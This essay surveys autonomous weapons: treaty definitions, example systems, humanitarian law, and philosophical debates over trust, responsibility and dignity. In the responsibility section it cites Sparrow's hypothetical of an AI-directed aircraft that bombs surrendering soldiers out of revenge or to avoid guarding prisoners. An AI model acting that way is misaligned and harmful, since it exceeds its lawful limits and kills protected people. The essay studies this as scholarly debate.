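# Autonomous weapons and rules for when to fire: can they be trusted between rival states and armed groups?

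## What an autonomous weapon is, and the law it must obey

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have had such weapons since 1980, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Better sensors and machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions, now let weapons recognise more kinds of target in more kinds of place. Some engineers and philosophers argue that autonomous weapons with built-in legal and ethical rules for when to fire could fight more lawfully than soldiers do. Whether anyone, especially an enemy, could trust those rules depends first on what counts as an autonomous weapon and what the law demands of the people who use one.

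A *firing rule* is any rule, written by hand or learned from data, that permits or forbids a weapon to attack a given target. Every autonomous weapon has one, which may be as simple as a pressure threshold or as complex as an image classifier with a list of protected buildings.

### Defining the weapon by what it does

Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to define an autonomous weapon. They have done so at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, run by consensus, that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 5 September 2026 its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text, as Reuters reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the agreed definition, which covers a system that can identify, select and engage (attack)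 a target without its operator taking part, and whose attack can cause loss of life. The definition does not require the weapon to use artificial intelligence or have a particular appearance.

The definition of an autonomous weapon leaves room for dispute over what counts as "selecting" a target. According to the lawyer Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), these weapons are usually assumed not to make up their own lists of enemies. People describe a class of targets, such as vehicles that match certain parameters, and the machine searches an area for anything that fits. A government could therefore claim that its own people had selected the targets and that the weapon was not autonomous. The December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* (2025), from the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), blocks that claim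 by stating that an operator's setting of target parameters does not exclude a system from the definition. According to the *CCW Report*, a record of the talks by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the clause arose because the chair had put "identify" back beside "select and engage", and some delegations worried that the extra verb would narrow the definition.

The clause makes sense because describing a class of targets is different from picking out one of them. An officer who sends a weapon after "rocket launchers in this valley" knows what kind of thing it will hit. But the Turkish news site Anews points out that he may not know which one it will hit, or when or where, so he cannot know who will be standing next to it.

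At the September 2026 session, the chair said the group treats a weapon as autonomous if it works out which objects within a category to attack, but not if the attackers have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. The chair added that the classification depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. This account relies on the United Nations' automatic transcript, which is not an official record.

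### Five hard cases

The landmine is the oldest candidate. It fires when something presses a plate or pulls a wire, with no human involved after the soldier who laid it has left. Lundgren and Wood count landmines among the weapons that the usual functional definition covers. The definition sets no minimum quality for the firing rule, so it covers mines even though a pressure plate cannot tell a child from a soldier. States may still exclude mines by name, since the December draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later and mines already have their own CCW protocol.

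A ship's close-in defence gun is easier to classify. The US Navy developed the best-known one, Phalanx, and more than twenty other states adopted it. It is autonomous because, as Sari notes, it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses the kill with no input from an operator during the engagement. Phalanx causes little alarm, and people hesitate to call it autonomous, because it defends a ship against missiles, usually far from civilians. But on the chair's reading, a defensive purpose is irrelevant to whether a weapon is autonomous.

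Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. *Target Selection by Machines* (Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes how it works. A crew can launch Harpy with no intelligence on where any target is. It searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, Harpy aborts the attack. People decided that enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match has to be, but Harpy is autonomous because it finds the particular radar itself. Its library is a very clear example of a firing rule.

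Drones with terminal guidance are harder to classify. Terminal guidance is the last stage of an attack, in which a drone follows a target by itself, often after losing its radio link. Suppose a pilot sees a truck on the video feed, marks it and approves the attack. Jamming then cuts the link, but the drone keeps tracking the truck and hits it. The pilot selected that target. A US Defense Department directive that Sari quotes classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The chair's reading leads to the same conclusion.

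Now suppose a software update lets the drone look for another truck when it loses the first one behind trees. The drone has become an autonomous weapon, though its airframe looks the same. The definition rests on capability, so the drone would apparently still meet it even if the owner promised never to use the new mode. The chair's statement leaves unclear how to treat the updated drone when soldiers send it against a single marked truck.

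Software that proposes targets for a person to approve falls outside the definition. According to press reports that Sari cites, Israel's Habsora system cross-references telephone, image and location data and suggests targets to intelligence analysts. Sari treats it as a decision-support system rather than a weapon, because it applies no force itself and at least one human decision comes between its output and an explosion. The legal distinction is clear, but he also observes that such software can reduce the operator's part to confirming what the machine proposes, and such approval may do little to restrain the use of force.

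Lundgren and Wood think the functional definition is too broad for most purposes because it covers mines, missile interceptors and hunting drones alike. They also dislike the loss-of-life wording, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. Narrower definitions have a worse defect, which is that they can exclude weapons already in use. Britain's defence ministry once defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons and had no intention of developing any. The broad definition is better for judging firing rules because it includes the weapons that already have them.

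### From detection to damage assessment

An attack has many stages besides the shot, which Sari describes, drawing on NATO doctrine. For targets that a force knows about in advance, the process is slow. The commander decides which types of target matter. Analysts locate and describe candidates, other staff test the intelligence behind each one, and reviewers check whether it is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the force's own orders. Commanders then rank and approve the remaining candidates. Just before firing, the crew must still confirm that the target in front of them is the one on the list.

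For targets that appear without warning, forces compress all this into seven steps. They find (detect something of interest), fix (establish what and where it is), track (follow it as it moves), target (choose whether to strike and with what), engage (strike), exploit (collect any intelligence the strike has yielded) and assess (establish the damage and whether to strike again).

An autonomous weapon takes over the later part of this work. Harpy finds and strikes the target, but people made most of the targeting decision when they filled the library. Sari expects this division to last for the foreseeable future because a munition has far less computing power and intelligence than a headquarters.

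Writers classify weapons by the person's role in an attack. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves the attack. With a person *on the loop*, it fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the person *out of the loop*, it selects and attacks targets without supervision. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, treats the difference between the second and third arrangements as one of degree. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence also allow for human control, but the entry puts all of them out of the loop because a person watches and reacts so much more slowly than the machine. The US directive likewise counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator supervises it and can override it, though a supervisor who has time to act may prevent a disaster.

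### What the law demands

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It binds every party, including armed groups, and applies to autonomous weapons without any new treaty. It imposes obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines", according to the December draft from the GGE on LAWS. A weapon therefore cannot break the law, though the people who plan, order or launch its attacks can.

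*Distinction* is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. *Proportionality* forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. Attackers have to verify a target before they weigh the harm, because they can't judge the danger to bystanders without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it.

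Autonomous weapons are hardest to reconcile with the duty to verify targets, set out in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, splits this duty into four tasks: gather information about the prospective target, judge how reliable the information is, decide the target's legal status, and confirm that the object about to be hit is that target. People can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but they cannot confirm then that an object a sensor detects later is a launcher and not, in his example, an ice-cream van.

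The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes this law, has a strict answer. As Sari reports its position, people must satisfy themselves at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and period of its operation. That is why the ICRC wants tight limits on target types, duration and territory. Sari replies that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found, so part of the duty stays open after launch. He sees three ways to meet it:

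- The weapon hands control back to a person before it strikes, which costs the speed that armies wanted from it.
- The weapon makes the remaining assessments itself, which he considers beyond current systems where proportionality is concerned.
- The weapon breaks off whenever an attack would raise a question that it cannot answer. This is technically the easiest course, but the weapon would have to abandon any strike likely to damage a civilian object.

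Sari seems right about the timing, but the ICRC's limits are still sensible because a smaller area and a shorter mission leave fewer decisions to the machine alone.

The law also protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. A soldier who is a lawful target can become protected in a moment, while still in uniform and with a rifle beside him. The related ban on declaring "no quarter" forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is difficult to envisage autonomous weapons being used against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of violating these protections, in addition to the risk to civilians.

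It therefore proposes to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank remains a military object, but its crew can still climb out and surrender, so the restriction reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

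*Rules of engagement* are a force's own orders on when its members may use force. They must stay within the law and are often stricter than it. For example, a commander may rule out lawful targets near a border for fear of widening the war. NATO's validation review checks proposed targets against both the law and the rules of engagement, and may place them on a restricted list or a no-strike list. A firing rule for a real force would need to include both the law and the rules of engagement. Because rules of engagement can change overnight rather than over decades, as treaties do, a weapon's owner will often have good reason to rewrite its firing rule in the middle of a war.

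### Machine ethics and the five questions of trust

*Machine ethics* is the attempt to build moral or legal constraints into a machine's own decisions. The best-known proposal for weapons is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, software that blocks any lethal action that violates its coded constraints. A machine can apply such constraints without understanding them. According to the *Warfare* entry, no weapon yet has anything like moral agency, but a program that blocks fire inside a circle drawn around a hospital would still count as machine ethics.

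*Fully robotic warfare* would be fighting in which machines carry out every attack for one or all sides, with no soldiers on the battlefield. It is an extreme case, and Sari finds no existing system that automates all of target selection. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, or fear prosecution for obeying it, so removing them would leave the firing rule as the last restraint before an attack.

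Whether such a rule can be trusted depends on five questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others, as Harpy illustrates.

1. Is the rule right? The library has to contain military radars and leave out, for instance, those of civilian airports. "Attack any radar in the library" also has to be a lawful instruction when people live beside the radar.
2. Does the machine follow it? A faultless library is no use if damage, noise or a decoy leads the receiver to a false match.
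3. Does the owner leave it in place? The owner can add signals to the library, or accept looser matches, and the munition will look exactly as it did before.
4. Can a rival check it? From the ground, the rival sees a munition and not its code. Turkey put on record in Geneva, in the United Nations transcript, that nothing in the agreed text should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.
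5. What of fighters who have no such rule? The ICRC warns that states and non-state armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons made to attack people. IHL binds those groups too, but a legal duty does not put a constraint into anyone's software, and an army that has restrained its own weapons may find itself facing others that will fire at anything.

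## Whether a machine may decide to kill

Some philosophers would forbid armies to use an autonomous weapon even if its firing rule were lawful, it followed that rule every time, and its owner never tampered with it. Others would say that armies had a duty to use such a weapon. This disagreement matters for trust between enemies because a good enough test could make the weapon acceptable if the only problem is that machines make mistakes, but no test or inspection could do so if a machine may never decide to kill.

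*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) uses "decide" in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop when a light is about to turn red. A machine can decide in this sense without consciousness or a conscience. Some arguments about autonomous weapons require only this kind of decision, but others work only if the machine is more like a person.

### The case for robots without fear or revenge

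Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, argued for armed robots in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). In the same year the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended drones on a different ground, the duty not to risk soldiers' lives needlessly. Joined together, their arguments run as follows:

1. Soldiers often break the law of war, and fear, anger, revenge and the wish to survive are among the main causes.
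2. Robots need have none of these, and could have better sensors than people.
3. Robots could therefore come to obey the law better than soldiers do in the same circumstances.
4. Whoever orders someone to achieve a good goal should choose a means that spares that person needless lethal risk, unless it is unjust or makes the world worse.
5. Once robots obey the law at least as well as soldiers, an army with a just cause should therefore send robots.

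Arkin gives several reasons for the second premise. A soldier who is unsure whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first to stay alive, whereas a robot can wait and risk being destroyed. Robots could carry radar that sees through walls, and could combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. They could also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into the pattern they already expect. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots serving beside soldiers could also record and report what everyone did, which might discourage crimes.

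He bases the first premise on a survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's Office published in November 2006.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should receive dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
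| Had met ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or get important information. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. Arkin also cites an older study of Vietnam veterans. It found that 8% of men in light combat, a third of those in moderate combat and all of those in heavy combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants.

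These figures are bad, but they are not enough to support the argument. Most of them record attitudes. The 10% had hit or kicked people or damaged property, which is far less serious than killing. The *Warfare* entry says that the soldiers counted by the reporting question "would not report" a killing, but the count includes anyone who was undecided. Above all, the survey gives no rate of unlawful killings, which a robot would have to improve on.

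Arkin reproduces a list of reasons why people kill civilians, which includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, punishment to force compliance, and the calculation that killing civilians will help win the war. He says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That is true of the machine, but leaders are often the ones who reason this way, and a robot would feel no disgust at their orders. Arkin also cites a study of the Second World War in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since disputed that figure, but if many soldiers really are reluctant to kill, replacing them with robots removes a restraint as well as a source of crimes.

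The most serious objection is that the third premise concerns what robots *could* do, while an army has to choose among weapons that exist. Arkin is "convinced" that robots can outperform soldiers ethically, but he calls his first steps very preliminary and says it is too early to tell whether the work will succeed. The problems he lists as unsolved include putting the law into a form that machines can use, telling combatants from noncombatants, and making clear who is responsible for what. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Robots at war* (2019) imagines a robot killing a child who points her ice cream at it because she wants to share. Better image recognition may well prevent that mistake, but it will be harder to recognise that a man holding a rifle is about to surrender.

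Arkin's defenders answer that critics set the bar too high. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that a robot need only be morally better than the average human soldier, not perfect. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but an army can also send a robot that a person controls by radio. A remotely piloted machine is as expendable as an autonomous one and can carry the same sensors, and its pilot is not afraid of dying. Autonomy adds only speed, freedom from the pilot's anger or indifference, and the ability to keep operating when jamming cuts the link. Pilots' indifference is a real concern. Arkin writes of "numbed killing" by crews on the other side of the world, and notes that abuses occurred with piloted drones.

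Remote control weakens the fourth premise too. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) explains that Strawser calls this premise the Principle of Unnecessary Risk and sees drones as the latest in a long line of weapons, from spears to tanks, that move soldiers further from harm. A crew in Nevada is already out of harm's way, so the principle gives little reason to take the decision to fire from them. It has more force for drone pilots who work near the front, where the enemy hunts them. In either case, the duty to reduce soldiers' risk is conditional, since a means that kills more civilians makes the world worse.

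### Who answers for a wrongful killing

A *responsibility gap* is a wrongful killing for which nobody can fairly be held to account. The best-known argument that autonomous weapons would create such gaps comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted to avenge other robots. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the machine does it.

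1. An army may use a means of war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses its targets in ways that its programmers and commander neither control nor predict.
3. People cannot fairly answer for what they neither control nor predict.
4. The machine cannot answer for it either, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for these deaths, and an army may not use the weapon.

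Sparrow defends the first premise as the minimum respect we owe an enemy. Relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. The premise also has practical support, because the law of war would restrain very little if courts had no one to prosecute.

He then rules out each candidate. Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but not if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Nor can they foresee everything a machine will do once it learns from experience, and he compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Sparrow accepts that a commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, and for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote, but he thinks this stops being fair when the machine really chooses. The machine itself could be punished only if it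 could suffer in a way that might move people to sympathy or remorse. It would then be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to this part of the argument, but no weapon in service comes close to meeting Sparrow's conditions.

Sparrow compares robots with child soldiers to show that the gap is possible. Child soldiers act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but they understand too little for us to blame them. He expects robots to stay in the same position for the foreseeable future.

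Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda and armed them. Nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. The same holds when the task is innocent. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys and stays at home is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. By the same reasoning, people who arm a nearly autonomous machine are responsible for what it does.

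The reply rebuts the comparison, but Kony and the careless driving teacher are both plainly at fault, so it leaves open the case of a commander who used a well-tested weapon exactly as instructed and still killed a family. To address this case, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. A bridge, for example, has to carry a stated load in stated weather. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over a five-ton bridge, the driver is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, possibly nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere.

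A military robot would also have a tolerance level for how reliably it attacks only combatants. Engineers would be responsible for building the robot to that standard, commanders for staying within its conditions of use, and governments for setting and enforcing the standard. If the standard allowed, for example, one noncombatant to be attacked for every hundred combatants, nobody would be to blame for that noncombatant's death. Simpson and Müller concede that such a death goes against a right, but deny that it is necessarily an injustice.

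A natural objection is that the victims never agreed to this. Country B sends robots to keep its soldiers safe, while country A's civilians bear the risk of malfunctions. Simpson and Müller answer with a set of imaginary policies, the first two taken from the philosopher James Lenman. Each policy applies to 20 million people who start with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
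|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes fewer deaths than E but is objectionable, because it multiplies one group's risk by five for the sake of everyone else. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer still, but sending robots cannot achieve it, because that removes all danger to B's soldiers and leaves some for A's civilians. If those civilians face a lower risk of unjust death from a force with robots than from an all-human one, sending robots resembles G, and they have reason to accept it. If the risk is higher, sending robots resembles F and is wrong. Simpson and Müller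 also require the risk from a force with robots to be as low as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, especially under water, in air combat, or against armoured vehicles with a distinctive shape and heat signature.

This is a better test than asking whether somebody is always to blame, but it has two weaknesses. First, it compares the risk with robots to the risk without them, so it misses the possibility that cheap and bloodless wars will become more frequent. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that this is a serious objection they have not answered. Second, B's weapons inspectors work for B, but the lives that depend on the tolerance level they set are those of A's civilians, who have no say in it and may never learn what it is. A bridge inspector, by contrast, works for the public that crosses the bridge.

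Himmelreich grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control. He attacks the second premise instead, arguing that the commander does have control of a relevant kind. He says that a person controls an outcome *x* if there is an order such that:

- if the person gave it, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if the person did not give it, *x* would not occur in any of them.

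Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack lawful targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for lawful targets and bombs them. She does not control whether these particular soldiers die, because in many similar situations the drone would have classified them correctly. But she does control whether people in the region face the risk of such a mistake, because she decides whether to send the drone. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is a sufficient basis for part of her responsibility. She may not deserve blame, but she owes an explanation and perhaps an apology.

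His argument applies only where the commander had a real choice about sending the weapon, and he sets aside what she knew, which seems to be the harder issue. A commander who has a tested error rate for this weapon in this kind of terrain knowingly accepts a risk, as a gunner does. If the manufacturer never measured the rate, or a software update has made it obsolete, she doesn't know how large the risk is. She could still be reckless to go ahead, but much of the fault may lie with whoever told her the weapon was ready. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute, likewise argues that the ethical problem is insufficient predictability, not the machine's lack of responsibility. It adds that a detailed record of what the system considered and rejected could provide evidence against a commander that human memory under stress often cannot.

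The state could also be held responsible. International law already makes states answerable for violations by their armed forces, including by paying compensation. Simpson and Müller's discussion of medicines shows how this could work without anyone being at fault. A company that sells a valuable drug with a rare side effect may owe the patient compensation even though it was right to sell it. State liability would give governments a reason to buy reliable weapons, but it would not put anyone in prison, and relatives might receive money without an explanation. According to *Humanity in War*, criminal law was not designed for autonomous machines, and applying it could leave nobody accountable or punish users who had little influence on the outcome.

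Some philosophers would therefore assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do. This would identify someone as responsible, but it would not give relatives the reasons that Sparrow thinks they should hear. It would work better if the person who signed could also ground the weapons. Miller, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025), treats responsibility as collective, shared by people in several roles. He would prohibit weapons with a person out of the loop but permit some with a person on the loop, under restrictive conditions. But the more roles there are, the more easily each holder can blame another, so the law would have to specify each role's obligations beforehand.

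Sparrow describes the responsibility gap that arises when an army fields a weapon whose behaviour nobody has tried to establish, but his argument does not show that autonomous weapons must create one.

### The artillery shell and the sniper

Sparrow also wrote that an army treats its enemies as vermin if no one takes responsibility for killing them. The thought behind this can stand without any worry about courts or blame. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, argued in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a similar concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The argument from dignity can be put like this:

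1. Everyone is owed respect as a person, including an enemy soldier whom it is lawful to kill.
2. To kill someone with respect, whoever makes the decision must recognise that the target is a person whose life has value.
3. A machine cannot recognise this.
4. A machine that decides whom to kill therefore violates its victims' dignity, however accurate it is.

A sniper who watches a soldier through a telescopic sight for ten minutes before shooting him knows that he is killing a particular man, and can hold his fire if the man raises his hands. A gun crew that shells a map reference ten kilometres away knows only that enemy soldiers are probably there, and may kill a man whom none of the crew has ever seen.

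If the second premise requires recognition of the individual, artillery violates dignity as badly as a robot does, and hardly anyone thinks armies must give up artillery for this reason. If it requires only that a person decide to use deadly force against the enemy and answer for it, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon meets the requirement as fully as one who orders a barrage. In 2016 the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher similarly doubted that autonomous weapons threaten their victims' dignity in any way that other long-range weapons do not.

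Defenders of the argument can reply that a robot differs from a shell. Gunners choose a place to shell, and chance determines who is standing there. A robot that targets people picks out one man and leaves the man beside him, as a sniper does, but it is no more aware of its target than a shell is. This does seem to be a difference, but it means that the robot kills selectively, which usually counts in a weapon's favour.

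Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect* (2016), where he allowed that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains was better than critics admitted. He also argued that the strongest form of the dignity argument requires us to regard the robot itself as doing the killing. If the robot is only a means by which a commander kills, whether using it shows disrespect is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow still thinks this is enough to justify a ban.

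Simpson and Müller draw a different lesson from convention, expecting the horror of being killed by a machine to fade as people get used to the idea. They cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's observation that a punch in the mouth is an insult as well as an injury only because our culture treats it as an insult. Artillery may once have seemed a shameful way to kill, but soldiers got used to it, and people also resisted self-checkout tills at first. Simpson and Müller admit that nobody can know whether the horror will fade, since most people will never meet an armed robot in daily life. They also concede that it might be strong enough for people to prefer a higher risk of being killed by human soldiers, much as some shoppers would rather pay more than see part of the price go in tax.

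Predicting that people will eventually accept machines deciding to kill is a weak reply to those who object now. Norms against a weapon can also grow stronger, as they did against anti-personnel mines. But a civilian who would be safer with autonomous weapons has a strong complaint against anyone who forbids them in the name of her dignity.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for an objection to autonomous weapons that does not also condemn long-distance weapons guided by humans. The moral equality of combatants is the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill one another. One might see it as a bargain in which each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other soldiers, who have given up the same right and understand what a life is worth. A robot has no such right to give up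 and does not understand what a life is worth. This explains why a shell might be acceptable and a robot not, since a soldier fires the shell. But a soldier also launches the robot, so the explanation again depends on treating the robot as the one who kills. It also does not specifically address civilians, who never made the bargain.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not remove. They complained that existing objections tended to rest on shortcomings that might disappear, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015). Strawser had defended drones five years earlier.

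They make two objections. One is that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, because applying any rule to a new case itself takes judgment. This is a claim about what machines can do, and a machine that judged as well as people would refute it for practical purposes. The other objection grants the machine all the competence anyone could want:

1. There is a serious moral reason not to entrust life-and-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
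2. Acting for a reason requires certain attitudes, such as believing that a fact counts in favour of an act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. There is therefore a serious moral reason not to let machines make these decisions, even if they would decide exactly as a good soldier would.

The argument relies on imagined soldiers. One is a racist who joins up because he wants to kill people of a certain race, but he breaks no law and shoots only lawful targets. Another is a sociopath who is unmoved by moral considerations but follows his orders perfectly. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even though neither does anything that a decent soldier would not do. Armies do recruit some sociopaths by accident, but Purves and colleagues think a policy of filling the ranks with them would be quite different. They see the deployment of autonomous weapons as a policy of that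 kind.

Real soldiers, however, often act for bad reasons, as Arkin's survey suggests. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On this view, reasons for action favour human soldiers only if we imagine ideal soldiers. A machine resembles the sociopath, who merely lacks a good motive, but not the racist, who has a vicious one. Someone choosing between an army of sociopaths who never broke the law and an ordinary army that sometimes did might reasonably hesitate. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also denies that the argument rules out these weapons in principle.

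The reasons that matter may be those of the person using the weapon. Wood, in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those that replace it, and argues that people can keep control and responsibility when they use a system to extend their will. Nobody objects to rifles for lacking reasons to fire, because the person holding one has reasons. If a commander sends a weapon into a valley to destroy rocket launchers and it destroys them, her reasons explain the attack. Purves and colleagues could answer that she had no reason to kill this particular crew, because she did not know they existed, but the same is true of an officer who orders a barrage.

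Wood's distinction makes the answer depend on how people use a weapon, not only on its design. The same drone could extend an officer's will when she sends it after a convoy she has studied, but replace her will when she releases it over a city for a week.

This argument is also in tension with the responsibility gap. Sparrow assumes that the machine acts on something like beliefs and desires of its own, which is why he thinks its commander is not responsible for what it does. Purves and colleagues deny that it has any. Someone could hold both positions by saying, as Himmelreich does for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon is a minimal agent, able to form beliefs and make decisions but not to bear responsibility. But the less of a mind the machine has, the more it looks like a tool, and the more natural it is to hold its user responsible.

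Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers could outweigh their objection to autonomous weapons. They consider a future landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. It would face an objection that an ordinary mine does not, because only it would choose whom to kill, but they accept that it could still be the better weapon overall.

### If the machine never made a mistake

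One hypothetical weapon never attacks anyone the law protects. It recognises every surrender and calls off every strike that would do excessive harm to civilians.

Such a weapon would prove Arkin right, since the only doubt about his argument is whether anyone can build one. Strawser's duty would also apply in full, at least where the alternative is sending soldiers on foot. Neither argument would justify giving the weapon to an aggressor, who could use it to conquer a neighbour without breaking any rule about how to fight.

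A perfect weapon would largely close the responsibility gap. It would spare the column of surrendering soldiers in Sparrow's example, and a commander who knew how it behaved could answer for the lawful deaths it caused, as a gunner does. Some of the problem would remain if nobody had good evidence that the weapon was perfect, because the commander who launched it would be gambling with other people's lives, and the good outcome would be luck.

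The argument from right reasons would still apply to a weapon that never killed a civilian unlawfully, since a flawless machine would have no better motives than a clumsy one. But that argument allows for benefits to outweigh the objection, and such a weapon would offer about as large a benefit as one could ask for. The dignity argument is the only one of the four that might forbid the weapon altogether, and it can do so only if the weapon, rather than its commander, counts as the killer. Anyone who rejects that description is left with a convention, which armies and the public may keep or abandon.

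## The legal judgments a firing rule has to capture

A weapon that never attacked anyone the law protects would have to judge correctly what an object is, what a person intends, and how much a military gain is worth. Sensors can often identify an object, but they can't measure intent or the value of a military gain.

### Recognising an object and recognising a status

Distinction requires recognising both objects and legal status. Recognising an object means matching sensor readings to a type of thing, such as a tank, a uniform or a rifle. Status requires a legal conclusion, for example that a man is a civilian who is directly taking part in hostilities and so has no protection from attack while he does it.

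Machines are increasingly good at recognising objects. In *Out of the Loop*, the lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) pointed out that sensors could already measure an object's shape, size and speed, identify what it was made of and how it was propelled, and intercept its radio signals. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) suggested that a robot might find enemy soldiers by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

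A rule to fire on anyone carrying a gun would also target farmers and shopkeepers, who own guns in many war zones. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives a harder example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He is a lawful target during the theft if he steals them to help the other side, but not if he steals them for personal gain, because then he is not taking part in hostilities. A camera would record the same scene in both cases. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when they are in doubt, but it does not say how much doubt is enough, so whoever writes the firing rule would have to choose a figure.

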